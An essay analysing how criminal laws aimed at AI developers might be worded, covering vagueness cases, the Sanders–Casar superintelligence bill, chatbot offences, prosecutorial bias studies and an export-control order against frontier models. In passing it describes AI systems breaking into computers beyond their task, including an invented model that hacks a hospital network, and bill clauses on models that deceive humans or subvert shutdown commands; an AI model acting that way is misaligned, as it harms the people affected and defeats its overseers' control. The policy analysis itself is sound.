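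*Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) best illustrates that last point. A truck carrying carbon disulphide, a highly flammable liquid, exploded in the Holland Tunnel and injured about 60 people. Federal rules told drivers carrying such cargo to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". That wording is at least as loose as most proposed AI offences. The Court still let the prosecution go ahead because the law punished only those who "knowingly" broke the rule. Prosecutors would have to prove that a safer, practicable route existed and that the company either knew about it or deliberately avoided finding out.

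The word "knowingly" helped in *Boyce* because it applied to a specific fact, the existence of a safer route, rather than to a vague word such as "unsafe". A legislature could follow *Boyce* by punishing a developer that knew of a practicable way to make a release safer and released the model without it. Under such a law, prosecutors in the hospital example would look for a fix that engineers had proposed and the executive had rejected.

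### Why courts usually narrow a law instead

Judges seldom strike down a criminal law for vagueness if they can save it by reading it more narrowly. Four modern cases follow this pattern. In the first, the appeal of Enron's former chief executive Jeffrey Skilling, the Supreme Court limited the honest-services law.

| Case | Broad wording | What prosecutors applied it to | The narrower reading |
|---|---|---|---|
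| *Skilling* (2010) | Depriving others of "honest services" | Misleading shareholders about Enron's finances | Bribes and kickbacks only |
| *Bond* (2014) | Using a "chemical weapon" | A woman who spread irritant chemicals on her husband's lover's door handle, causing a minor burn | Not an ordinary local assault |
| *Yates* (2015) | Destroying any "tangible object" to obstruct an investigation | A fisherman whose crew threw undersized fish overboard | Only objects that record or preserve information |
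| *McDonnell* (2016) | An "official act" in return for gifts | A governor who arranged meetings for a businessman | A formal exercise of government power, not just a meeting |

These decisions show that courts can restrain a prosecutor with a broad statute, but they came late for the defendants. John Yates had already served his 30 days in jail when the Court ruled that the statute used against him didn't cover fish. Bob McDonnell, the former governor of Virginia, waited almost two years after the jury's verdict for the Supreme Court's ruling, and his political career was over. Skilling won on honest-services fraud but still spent more than a decade in prison because other convictions stood.

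Judges would have less to guide them in interpreting an AI offence. In *Skilling*, they could see from decades of fraud cases that most involved bribes or kickbacks, so they limited the offence to those. They read the chemical-weapons law in light of the treaty it came from. Courts have no such history for "loss of control" or "unsafe deployment". The first judge to narrow one of those phrases would be inventing its core meaning, probably in a case where many people had just been hurt.

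### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, and its full text is now public as S. 5493. In their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors promised up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes as dissolution by a court. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fairly expresses how dangerous they think the technology is, but a regulator can weigh plutonium and has no comparably simple way to measure superintelligence.

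According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

To apply the phrase "most domains or tasks", a court needs a list of tasks and a human to compare the system with. Suppose a model outperforms the average adult on 90 tasks out of 100, a trained specialist on 55, and the best person alive on 30. It is superintelligent on the first two comparisons but not on the third. Suppose the defence then adds another 100 tasks, such as calming a frightened patient, at which the model is worse than everyone. The same model now beats the average adult on 45 per cent of the list and the specialist on about 28 per cent, so it is no longer superintelligent on any comparison.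 A jury would have to imagine the full range of human thought before it could decide whether a model outperforms people on most of it, much as judges in *Johnson* had to imagine the ordinary burglary.

The sponsors improved the definition. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that on the day they announced the proposal, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Under the early wording, a prosecutor could have used his statement as strong evidence that Astra matched human performance. Stan's account of the introduced bill includes neither "match or exceed" nor the language about easily modified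 systems.

The part about destroying or disempowering humanity is easier to understand but very hard to apply in time, because nobody can safely run the experiment that would prove a model capable of it. An executive could therefore know exactly what the law forbids and still have no way of knowing whether the company's newest model was legal.

To address this, the bill also bans systems that show earlier warning signs, and these clauses matter most to existing companies. It prohibits any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to help design nuclear,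 chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. The penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

"Greatly accelerate" is vague because it is a matter of degree. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the speed-up. People could disagree about whether a doubling counts as "greatly". But Reason points out that "automate" requires no such judgment, and that the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research and hack into computers.

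If the sponsors are right about that, frontier developers couldn't easily claim they lacked notice, since the law would plainly cover what they already do. The bill's breadth would be a bigger problem than its vagueness. All the leading developers would be violating it from the first day, along with their investors and perhaps anyone who had downloaded a capable open model, and the Justice Department would choose which of them to prosecute. A trait such as the capacity to deceive humans excludes few models, because any model that can play poker competently has it.

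Even the sponsors' documents were inconsistent about what should happen to a dangerous model. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, included systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban. Under the summary published with it, a new agency would supervise the removal of that same ability. A developer that found the ability in testing would have been unsure whether it had to fix the model or had already committed a crime. Press material isn't law, though, and a court would look to the text of the bill.

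One reasonable defence of loose wording is that nobody has a precise definition of superintelligence, and if Congress waits for one, somebody may build it first. Ganglani, though critical of the bill, accepts that too narrow a definition would catch nothing until it was too late. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence could also clear up much of the uncertainty. Companies would submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them to the public, so they could ask before acting, as the Court in *Hoffman Estates* thought businesses should. But the bill would pause advanced AI work at once, before the department had any staff to answer questions.

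That pause contains the clearest rule in the proposal. The section-by-section summary defines an advanced system as one trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, a figure an engineer can estimate before training starts.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its wording could still appear in a later law. In November Casar said the new Congress should prioritise a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Asked how a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Ganglani observes that even automated searches for better training settings, a routine part of machine learning, are a weak form of self-improvement.

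### Offences for chatbots

The GUARD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require chatbots to verify users' ages and keep minors away from some AI companions. The version introduced in October 2025 would also make it a crime to design or offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of soliciting or encouraging minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A separate offence applies the same mental states to chatbots that encourage or promote suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in spring 2026, though in August Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as only introduced.

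Both offences require at least recklessness, which ought to protect careful companies. The words "poses a risk" make that protection much weaker for the first offence. A chatbot with millions of teenage users will occasionally say something it shouldn't, however good its filters are, and its developer knows this. If any risk is enough, every such developer has the required state of mind. Recklessness normally requires a substantial and unjustified risk, so a judge would probably read the clause that way, but Congress could add those two adjectives to the text. The suicide offence is better drafted in this respect, since prosecutors would have to prove that the chatbot actually encourages suicide and that the developer knew or consciously ignored it.

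In RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), a lawyer at FIRE objects that officials would decide what it means to "encourage" or "promote" something. If a chatbot tells a suicidal teenager that many people have felt the same way, one reader might call that comfort and another encouragement. The verbs could still be workable, since juries already apply similar ones in cases about human accomplices, but courts demand more precision from laws that affect speech.

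The penalty is also vague. It is up to $100,000 per violation, but a violation could mean one badly designed chatbot or each harmful conversation. If a flawed chatbot had 5,000 harmful conversations, the maximum would be $100,000 on the first reading and $500 million on the second. A prosecutor negotiating a settlement would naturally start from the larger figure.

A bill filed in Tennessee in December 2025 went much further, proposing to make it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide or homicide, to offer emotional support through open-ended conversation, or to act as a companion. It also covered training a system to behave in ways that would make a user feel they could form a friendship with it. In Tennessee, Class A felonies include second-degree murder and carry sentences of at least 15 years.

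Most of this is reasonably clear. A company that trains a chatbot to comfort lonely people knows what it is doing, so neither the word "knowingly" nor the rule against vagueness would protect it. The clause wrongly treats comforting a widower and encouraging a suicide as equally serious crimes. The friendship clause is also vague, because guilt depends on how a future user might feel, and people form attachments even to machines that talk much less.

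### The hospital case under three wordings

Some invented numbers help compare ways of writing an offence. The developer's model tried to break into other computers in 12 of 1,000 runs in its first round of tests. Engineers spent a month working on the fault and repeated the test, and the model made no attempts in 1,000 runs. The developer filed both results with the government and released the model. Three months later, the model broke into the hospital's network.

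A clean test doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If the model's true rate of attempts is p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs is

(1 − p)^1000.

This comes to about 5 per cent when p is 0.003. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence, the second test can't rule out a rate of nearly 3 attempts in 1,000 runs, which is a quarter of the original rate. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks, it might make anywhere from zero to about 3,000 attempts.

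One possible offence is "releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of serious harm." Before release, the developer knows its test results but not how a jury will weigh them against the model's benefits. Honest experts for the defence and the prosecution could emphasise different figures. Since the offence requires no actual harm, a prosecutor could choose nearly any developer to charge at any time. The wording would probably still survive a constitutional challenge, because the Sherman Act's "unreasonable" standard did and most states already punish people who recklessly endanger others.

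An offence of **"causing serious harm by failing to take reasonable precautions"** gives a prosecutor far fewer companies to choose from, because there is no crime until a model has done serious damage. Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence is of this kind and puts the burden of proof on the company. A developer can study what its competitors do and what it has committed to in its own safety framework, but it can't know whether one more precaution will look obvious after an accident has revealed the weak point.

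Civil courts have a formula for this, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge: a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose two more months of testing would have cost the developer $50 million in delayed sales and would have prevented a break-in costing $1 billion. Testing was required if

probability × $1 billion > $50 million,

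which means a probability above 5 per cent. A developer facing a 6 per cent risk was careless and one facing a 4 per cent risk wasn't, but no existing test could tell them which they were. That is tolerable when the result is a bill for damages. Criminal negligence laws usually ask for a gross departure from reasonable care, and the word "gross" does a lot of work here, because a developer near the 5 per cent line would go free and one that had run no tests at all would not.

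If the offence is **"releasing a covered model without filing the required test report,"** the developer can know almost everything that matters before release. A 2025 bill from Hawley has a similar rule, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that don't comply with a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The two sides could still argue over questions such as whether a lightly retrained version is a new model, or whether use inside the company counts as a release. The second question would have decided whether the rule applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A prosecutor could still choose which late filers to charge, but could not charge a developer that had filed before release.

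| Wording | Whom a prosecutor could consider charging | Fixed the fault and filed | Filed the warning and fixed nothing | Released a safe model and never filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable risk | Nearly any developer, before or after harm | Arguable | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |
| No reasonable precautions | Developers whose models caused serious harm | Probably not guilty | Guilty once serious harm follows | Not guilty |
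| No test report | Developers that didn't file | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |

An offence of failing to file required paperwork is the easiest to word clearly, but it punishes the wrong developers. It acquits a developer that told the government its model attacks other computers and then released it, and it convicts one that released a harmless model but missed a filing. A legislature that wants to punish dangerous releases will have to use a word like "reasonable" or "reckless" somewhere. It can limit the vagueness this introduces by confining such words to cases where someone has been hurt or where the company's own records show that it knew of the danger.

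### How precise rules age

Exact thresholds also go out of date. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After two years the same ability takes about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. After three years it takes 3.7 × 10^24, and a developer can train the model without being covered. The threshold may also cover large models that have become harmless by comparison. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to presume that a model poses systemic risk, but lets the European Commission change it. This allows the threshold to be kept up to date, but it also gives officials a say in who is covered.

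Evasion is the other difficulty, and it has a long history in banking. Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Nobody has raised the figure, though $10,000 then would be roughly $80,000 now. People with something to hide soon began depositing $9,900 at a time, so in 1986 Congress supplemented this very clear rule with a much vaguer one, which made it a crime to split deposits in order to avoid the report. Tax officials then seized money from small businesses whose deposits merely looked suspicious, and a government inspector found in 2017 that most of the cash in a sample of these cases had come from legal sources. A developer that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations would invite a similar response, probably a law against deliberately staying under the threshold.

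The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules are worth writing when the same situation comes up often, because each person who consults the rule is saved the effort of working out what a standard requires. By that reasoning, a precise rule suits cash deposits, which millions of people make, while an open-ended standard suits frontier model releases, because only a handful of companies make them and each release differs from the last. But his argument is about saving effort, and it assumes that officials apply a standard in good faith. With so few companies, a prosecutor who wanted to single one out would also find it easier to describe the case as unique.

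Antitrust law shows that a broadly worded offence can work for a long time, but that this depends on prosecutors' restraint. The Sherman Act's language has hardly changed since 1890. For decades the Justice Department kept it tolerable by bringing criminal charges mainly for plain misconduct such as price-fixing and leaving disputes about aggressive competition to civil courts. Executives could rely on that custom, but it was never in the statute. In 2022 the department announced that it would again prosecute attempts to monopolise a market as crimes, which it had not done for more than forty years, and the first person it convicted under the new policy ran a paving company in Montana. The change did not require Congress to amend the Act.

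## What studies show about political influence on prosecution

When a broad criminal law is fair only because prosecutors use it with restraint, as the Sherman Act was for decades, its fairness depends on who the prosecutors are. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have tried to measure whether American enforcers favour their political allies. Most of their data cover politicians and listed companies, and nobody has comparable data on AI developers.

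### Why bias is hard to measure

Comparing how often the government charges its supporters and its opponents is an obvious test for political influence, but can give misleading results. Suppose a new law covers 400 companies, half owned by supporters of the governing party and half by opponents.

| Invented example | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 200 | 200 |
| Companies that broke the law | 40 | 20 |
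| Companies charged, all of them guilty | 10 | 10 |
| Share of all companies charged | 5% | 5% |
| Share of lawbreakers charged | 25% | 50% |

A guilty opponent was twice as likely to face charges as a guilty supporter, but an outsider who counted companies and charges would conclude that the prosecutors were even-handed. Fair prosecutors who charged a quarter of the lawbreakers on each side would have charged ten supporters and five opponents, and the same outsider would have accused them of bias against supporters.

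Nobody knows how many companies broke the law. Some offences never come to light, and investigators who look harder at political opponents will find more of their offences. Prosecutors also close many cases without filing charges and keep those decisions secret. Uhlmann's study of environmental crime also lacks data on these cases. Companies that back different parties may also behave differently. If oil companies mostly back one party and software companies the other, their crimes will differ in kind and number whoever is in power.

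*Political Bias in U.S. Anticorruption Enforcement*, from the Global Anticorruption Blog, points out that a well-founded case can still be politically motivated. A conviction therefore doesn't rule out political motivation, and researchers have to look for indirect signs of it.

### Corruption cases against politicians

In 2006 the Bush administration sought to replace nine US attorneys, the presidential appointees who run federal prosecutions in each district. Some had investigated Republicans or declined to charge Democrats. A Justice Department inquiry later found that party politics was an important factor in several of the removals.

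The scandal prompted Gordon, in *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions* (2009), to examine whether prosecutors had used their discretion to persecute enemies or shield allies. Gordon's test compares the sentences of convicted allies and opponents, and treats lighter sentences for opponents as a sign that prosecutors were more willing to charge them. Suppose a biased prosecutor charges allies only if they stole more than $1 million, but charges opponents who stole more than $100,000. The convicted opponents will on average have stolen less, so they should receive shorter sentences.

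Gordon found this pattern in corruption cases under both President Clinton and President George W. Bush. Further evidence suggested that the results overstated the bias under Clinton and understated it under Bush.

This test is weak because a sentence depends on the plea deal as well as the crime. In *Tipping the Scales?*, Nyhan and Rehavi (2018) re-examined the question using Justice Department records of every federal case about state and local corruption filed from February 1993 to December 2008. They identified 1,931 of the 2,544 defendants and linked 489 of those to a party, 352 to the Democrats and 137 to the Republicans.

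Nyhan and Rehavi confirmed that the president's opponents got shorter sentences than members of his party, but only until 2005. Until then, judges had to follow federal sentencing guidelines, though prosecutors could recommend sentences below them. Prosecutors did so more often for opponents, perhaps because they feared looking soft on their own side. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court freed judges from the guidelines, and the gap disappeared. If the allies had really committed worse crimes, judges would presumably have kept giving them longer sentences. Nyhan and Rehavi also found that the two groups faced charges of similar severity. These findings are a good reason to doubt Gordon's interpretation, though neither study could include the allies whom prosecutors never charged.

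Nyhan and Rehavi found bias in the timing of charges. Among defendants charged within 24 weeks before or after an election, prosecutors charged 70 per cent of those from the opposing party before the vote, compared with 55 per cent of those from the president's party. Over the whole study period, cases against opponents took a median of 15 weeks from arrival to charge, compared with 45 weeks for allies.

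To check whether corruption cases bunch up before every November for some nonpolitical reason, Nyhan and Rehavi looked for the same drop among defendants with no party, and around the first Tuesday of November in years without an election. They found no significant drop in either. They estimate that the chance that a charged partisan was an opponent fell suddenly by about 50 percentage points on Election Day, but the margin of error runs from 8 to 92 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

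Prosecutors may have had a career reason for this timing. The table groups prosecutors by which political side they tended to charge before elections rather than after.

| Charged relatively more before elections | Assistant prosecutors who became US attorneys | US attorneys who became federal judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 10 of 94 (10.6%) | 6 of 37 (16.2%) |
| Neither side | 26 of 528 (4.9%) | 8 of 156 (5.1%) |
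| The president's party | 2 of 64 (3.1%) | 1 of 27 (3.7%) |

The differences are based on a few people and narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also don't prove that anybody earned a promotion this way, since prosecutors with political ambitions may differ from their colleagues in other ways. But the pattern can still influence ambitious prosecutors who notice it, even if it didn't cause any promotions.

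Nyhan and Rehavi think prosecutors fear for their professional reputations, so politics mainly affects decisions that outsiders can't check. Anyone can see a weak case fail in court, but only insiders know whether an indictment filed just before an election could have waited until after it. The restraint depends on that fear, however, and the data end in 2008. A prosecutor whose superiors openly reward loyalty has less to lose by bringing a weak case.

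Nyhan and Rehavi also describe unpublished work by Mitch Downey that is closer to a company's position. Downey compared unions that had endorsed candidates in very close congressional races. Luck largely decides such races, so unions that backed narrow losers shouldn't be more corrupt than unions that backed narrow winners. Yet federal labour investigators were significantly more likely to secure indictments of union leaders whose candidate had narrowly lost. This design accounts for real differences in conduct better than any of the others, but it can't distinguish hostility towards unions that backed losers from protection of unions that backed winners.

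### Connected companies and the stock-market regulator

Studies of companies mostly examine whether political ties bring leniency. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that companies with long-term political ties, measured by their campaign contributions and lobbying, were on average less likely to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American stock markets and brings civil cases. Those that did face enforcement paid lower penalties on average. Contributions helped most when they went to politicians who were well placed to put pressure on the SEC.

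That last result is the most persuasive, because it's hard to see why giving money to one member of Congress rather than another would be associated with better accounting. The main finding is easier to explain without political influence. Companies that can afford lobbyists can also afford good accountants and lawyers, so they may break fewer rules or defend themselves better.

Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found evidence that points the other way. SEC staff regularly review companies' filings and send letters questioning them. Politically connected companies were more likely to be reviewed, and their reviews raised more issues and involved more senior staff. Heese, Khan and Ramanna consider this inconsistent with the idea that companies have captured the agency. It may help explain Correia's result, since a company that has to correct its accounts after a letter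 might never face an enforcement case. But an agency could also question connected companies closely and then punish them lightly, so neither finding refutes the other.

Political influence needn't be corrupt. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (2015), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, observes that politicians may press the SEC on behalf of voters rather than donors. A senator who asks the agency to go easy on a company with 20,000 local workers may want to protect their jobs, but the company's competitors still get worse treatment.

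### Foreign companies

Brandon Garrett, whose book on corporate settlements is often cited by supporters of tougher enforcement, compared foreign and domestic corporate defendants in *Globalized Corporate Prosecutions* (2011). He combined his own database of a decade of corporate guilty pleas with federal sentencing records and data on deferred prosecution and similar agreements. He found that large foreign companies typically pleaded guilty and paid far higher fines than otherwise comparable American ones.

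Garrett later examined more than 2,250 corporate convictions and settlements from 2001 to 2012. Foreign companies paid an average fine of $35 million, more than seven times the $4.7 million average for domestic companies, according to the University of Virginia, where he then taught.

The ratio exaggerates any bias, because it compares very different defendants. American prosecutors rarely pursue a small foreign company, so the foreign group consists largely of multinationals accused of bribery or price-fixing, while the domestic group includes many local businesses. A few very large fines can also dominate an average. Siemens, the German engineering group, paid about $450 million in criminal fines for bribery in 2008, 96 times the average fine for a domestic defendant.

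Garrett's earlier comparison is better evidence because it tried to compare similar cases. Even there, nationality may be a proxy for knowing how to cooperate with prosecutors. American companies hire former federal prosecutors who know what kind of cooperation earns a lower penalty. A foreign company may learn this too late and pay more, even if no official was biased against it for being foreign.

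Policy can also affect which companies prosecutors charge. In June 2025, Justice Department guidelines told prosecutors handling foreign bribery to consider whether American companies had lost business because of the bribes, but not to single out companies by nationality. A prosecutor could follow both instructions and still charge mostly foreign companies, since a foreign company that wins a contract through bribery is more likely than an American one to have beaten an American bidder.

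### Cases the government drops

A government can help its allies by dropping cases as well as by not bringing them. Since January 2025, the main count of dropped corporate cases has come from Public Citizen, a progressive advocacy group that campaigns for tougher corporate enforcement and so has an interest in a large total.

The Trump administration inherited federal investigations, lawsuits and other measures against companies from President Biden. Public Citizen lists these cases and records what happens to them, using court, government and securities filings and news reports. It acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that an investigation doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. By early March 2025, it had counted 89 companies whose cases the administration had halted or moved to dismiss, according to Axios' *Dozens of companies get a pass from Trump administration, study finds*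 (2025). By October 2026, the number of companies with cancelled cases had reached 205, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*.

Claypool's *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown of the administration's first year, counting 145 cancelled and 14 frozen actions against 166 companies. A third of the actions belonged to the Justice Department and many of the rest to civil agencies, so this isn't a count of criminal cases. The totals are also approximate. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026), published the same day as the study, reported figures of 162 cancelled and 14 halted from the group behind it.

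The group counts very different events alike. One entry is a pardon, while another is the government's challenge to Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, which the government dropped after failing to get a temporary block on the deal. The group's estimate that 18 companies avoided $3.1 billion in penalties has a bigger problem, because well over half of that comes from Ripple, a cryptocurrency company whose penalty was set while Biden was still president. The SEC under Biden had sought $1.95 billion from Ripple, but a federal judge set the penalty at $125 million in August 2024. The new administration gave up only the chance to win more on appeal.

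In *Deleting Tech Enforcement*, Claypool (2025) counted 142 federal actions against technology companies at the start of Trump's term. By August 2025 the administration had withdrawn 38 of them and halted nine. Nearly half of these 47 concerned cryptocurrency, and another 11 concerned financial technology. Claypool argues that the technology sector benefited disproportionately, but the third of its cases that had ended or stalled was about the same share as for all cases on Public Citizen's *Tracker* when it listed 540 of them. On these figures, crypto companies seem to have done unusually well, but technology companies in general do not.

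The Justice Department says it changed its priorities. In April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors that the department was not a regulator of digital assets and should stop making crypto policy through prosecutions. A month later, Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, wrote that overbroad corporate enforcement burdened American businesses, and listed priorities such as health-care fraud and evasion of customs duties. The government used these arguments against overcriminalization to justify leniency. President Trump had also ordered a review of what he called the "weaponization" of enforcement under Biden. Public Citizen responded in an NPR report (Johnson, 2025) that punishing companies for breaking the law is not weaponization.

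The Justice Department's priorities changed far more widely than donations to Trump's inauguration could explain. Morales and Armstrong (2026), in *Trump’s Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration*, found that the department dropped 23,000 criminal investigations in six months, while it prosecuted 32,000 new immigration cases. It declined nearly 5,000 drug cases, 45 per cent more than the average for the three previous new administrations.

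A shortage of prosecutors can't explain every case, though. Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck company Nikola, after a jury had convicted him of fraud. The pardon didn't free any prosecutors to work on immigration, and it wiped out the more than $600 million in restitution that prosecutors had requested. Milton and his wife had given over $1.8 million towards Trump's re-election. According to news reports that Claypool cites, Trump also fired the prosecutor leading a case against the restaurant company Fat Brands and its former chief executive, and the department later moved to dismiss the charges. The company had given $100,000 to the inaugural fund.

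Claypool found that 55 of the 166 companies, a third, had ties to the administration, such as donations, shared lobbyists or business with the Trump family. This figure says little without the share of connected companies among those whose cases continued. Suppose the group was tracking 450 companies in all:

| Connected companies among the 450 (invented) | Connected companies that got relief | Other companies that got relief |
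|---|---|---|
| 150 | 55 of 150 (37%) | 111 of 300 (37%) |
| 75 | 55 of 75 (73%) | 111 of 375 (30%) |

In the upper row, connections made no difference, and in the lower row, they more than doubled a company's chances. Both rows are compatible with the published figure of one third. The upper row is plausible because donations are so common among large companies, and because the group's definition of a tie is broad enough to include a $50,000 gift from Cognizant, a technology services company with billions in revenue. Even if the lower row were correct, it wouldn't show that the money bought anything, because crypto companies had a reason to donate to a candidate who already agreed with them.

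Leniency also varied between presidents before 2025. Public Citizen's *FY 2024 Enforcement Report* (2025) reports that the Justice Department used deferred prosecution or similar agreements with about 24 per cent of corporate defendants in Trump's first term and 16 per cent under Biden. Voters are entitled to choose a government that is softer or tougher on business, but it is an abuse for that government to be softer on some companies than on others that did the same thing. Overall percentages can't show whether that happened.

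### When there are only a few possible defendants

An offence aimed at frontier developers would produce far less data than any of these studies had. Nyhan and Rehavi had data on 489 partisan defendants over 16 years and still could not determine whether the drop on Election Day was small or very large.

Imagine six frontier developers, three friendly to the government and three not, all of which have broken the same law. Prosecutors charge some of them and happen to choose only opponents. The chance that a prosecutor drawing names from a hat would do the same is

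- 1/2 if they charge one developer,
- 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5 if they charge two,
- 3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/20 if they charge all three opponents.

A pattern of prosecutions is usually taken seriously if the probability of it arising by chance is no more than one in twenty. The government would reach that threshold only if it indicted half the industry and everyone it charged was an opponent.

Even this assumes that the six cases are alike. In practice, one developer's model would have broken into a hospital's computers and another's would have leaked some passwords, and a prosecutor could always cite the difference. The labels wouldn't stay fixed either, since a company that quarrels with the White House in March may be on good terms with it by September.

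If, as the studies suggest, politics mostly affects decisions that outsiders can't check, prosecutors are less likely to bring a weak indictment against a disliked developer than to announce an investigation shortly before an election or let one into a politically friendly developer lapse. Six companies are too few for statistics to reveal either practice. Proof would have to come from the record of a particular case, such as a message between officials, a public threat, or a prosecutor's stated reasons for resigning.

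## How governments have used legal threats against AI companies

The record of a single case may show why officials acted even when there are too few companies for statistical analysis. Since 2023, critics have accused the Biden administration, the second Trump administration and Paris prosecutors of using the law against technology companies for political reasons. Nobody has proved a political motive in any of these cases. The officials relied on very different legal powers, only some of which were criminal.

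### The letter that took Fable 5 offline

According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June 2026 ordering it to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was on sale to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected customers could use it. Anthropic said it could comply in time only by switching both models off for everybody. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for customers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national-security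 grounds.

Exporters normally find out whether they need a licence by checking published rules and a public list of controlled items. The Commerce Department can also use a confidential "is informed" letter to notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Once the company has read the letter, going ahead without a licence breaks the law, even though the same transaction was legal the day before and may still be legal for a competitor.

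The government had used such letters before. In August 2022 it sent one telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and the department published a general rule six weeks later. A confidential letter can therefore be a sensible stopgap while officials write a rule for all companies, but it can also be a convenient way to single out one company, because officials don't have to send it to any others.

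The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind these letters, makes a wilful violation a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a fine of up to $1 million. The wilfulness requirement usually protects people who didn't know they were breaking the law, but an "is informed" letter removes most of that protection. Nobody at Anthropic could have been guilty of wilfully giving a foreigner access to Fable 5 on 11 June, because no one had told the company it needed a licence. An executive who left the model running on 13 June would have done so after the government's warning, and a sincere belief that the letter was invalid would have been a risky defence.

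Prison was probably not what made Anthropic comply, though. The same statute provides for civil penalties, which require no proof of intent. The maximum is $300,000 per violation (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If Anthropic had left Fable 5 on and 10,000 foreign customers had used it, and if each customer counted as one violation, the maximum would have been

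10,000 × $300,000 = $3 billion.

No court has decided whether to count customers, prompts or something else, and few companies would want to litigate the question. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the statute that companies ordinarily use to challenge agency actions in court. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece published in the days after the order, calls export control the "least answerable" instrument the administration had.

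### Whether access to a model is an export

Anthropic's customers typed prompts, and computers running Fable 5 sent back answers. Anthropic hadn't sent anyone a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why this kind of access may not be an export.

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, covered both sending or taking the models out of the country and releasing them to a foreign national. The regulations call such a release a "deemed export" when it happens in the United States. For example, giving secret turbine designs to a Brazilian engineer in Ohio counts as exporting them to Brazil.

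The answer then depends on what "release" means. When the Commerce Department revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one, because neither reveals the underlying technology. A Fable 5 customer never sees the model's architecture, source code or weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The department had also treated cloud computing, in which customers use someone else's computers over the internet, as a service outside the rules.

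The government's best reply is that access to Fable 5 may reveal the technology after all if a foreign laboratory can copy much of the model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic is badly placed to dismiss this argument because it has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted capabilities from its models.

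Harvard Law Review argues that the chance of distillation shouldn't turn a chatbot's answer into a controlled release, because the regulations don't treat ordinary software that way. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people mostly can't read. An engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export. The comparison seems sound, but it helps only foreign nationals who are in the United States, because shipping object code abroad can still be an export. For a customer in Toronto, the government would have to show that sending an answer amounts to sending the model.

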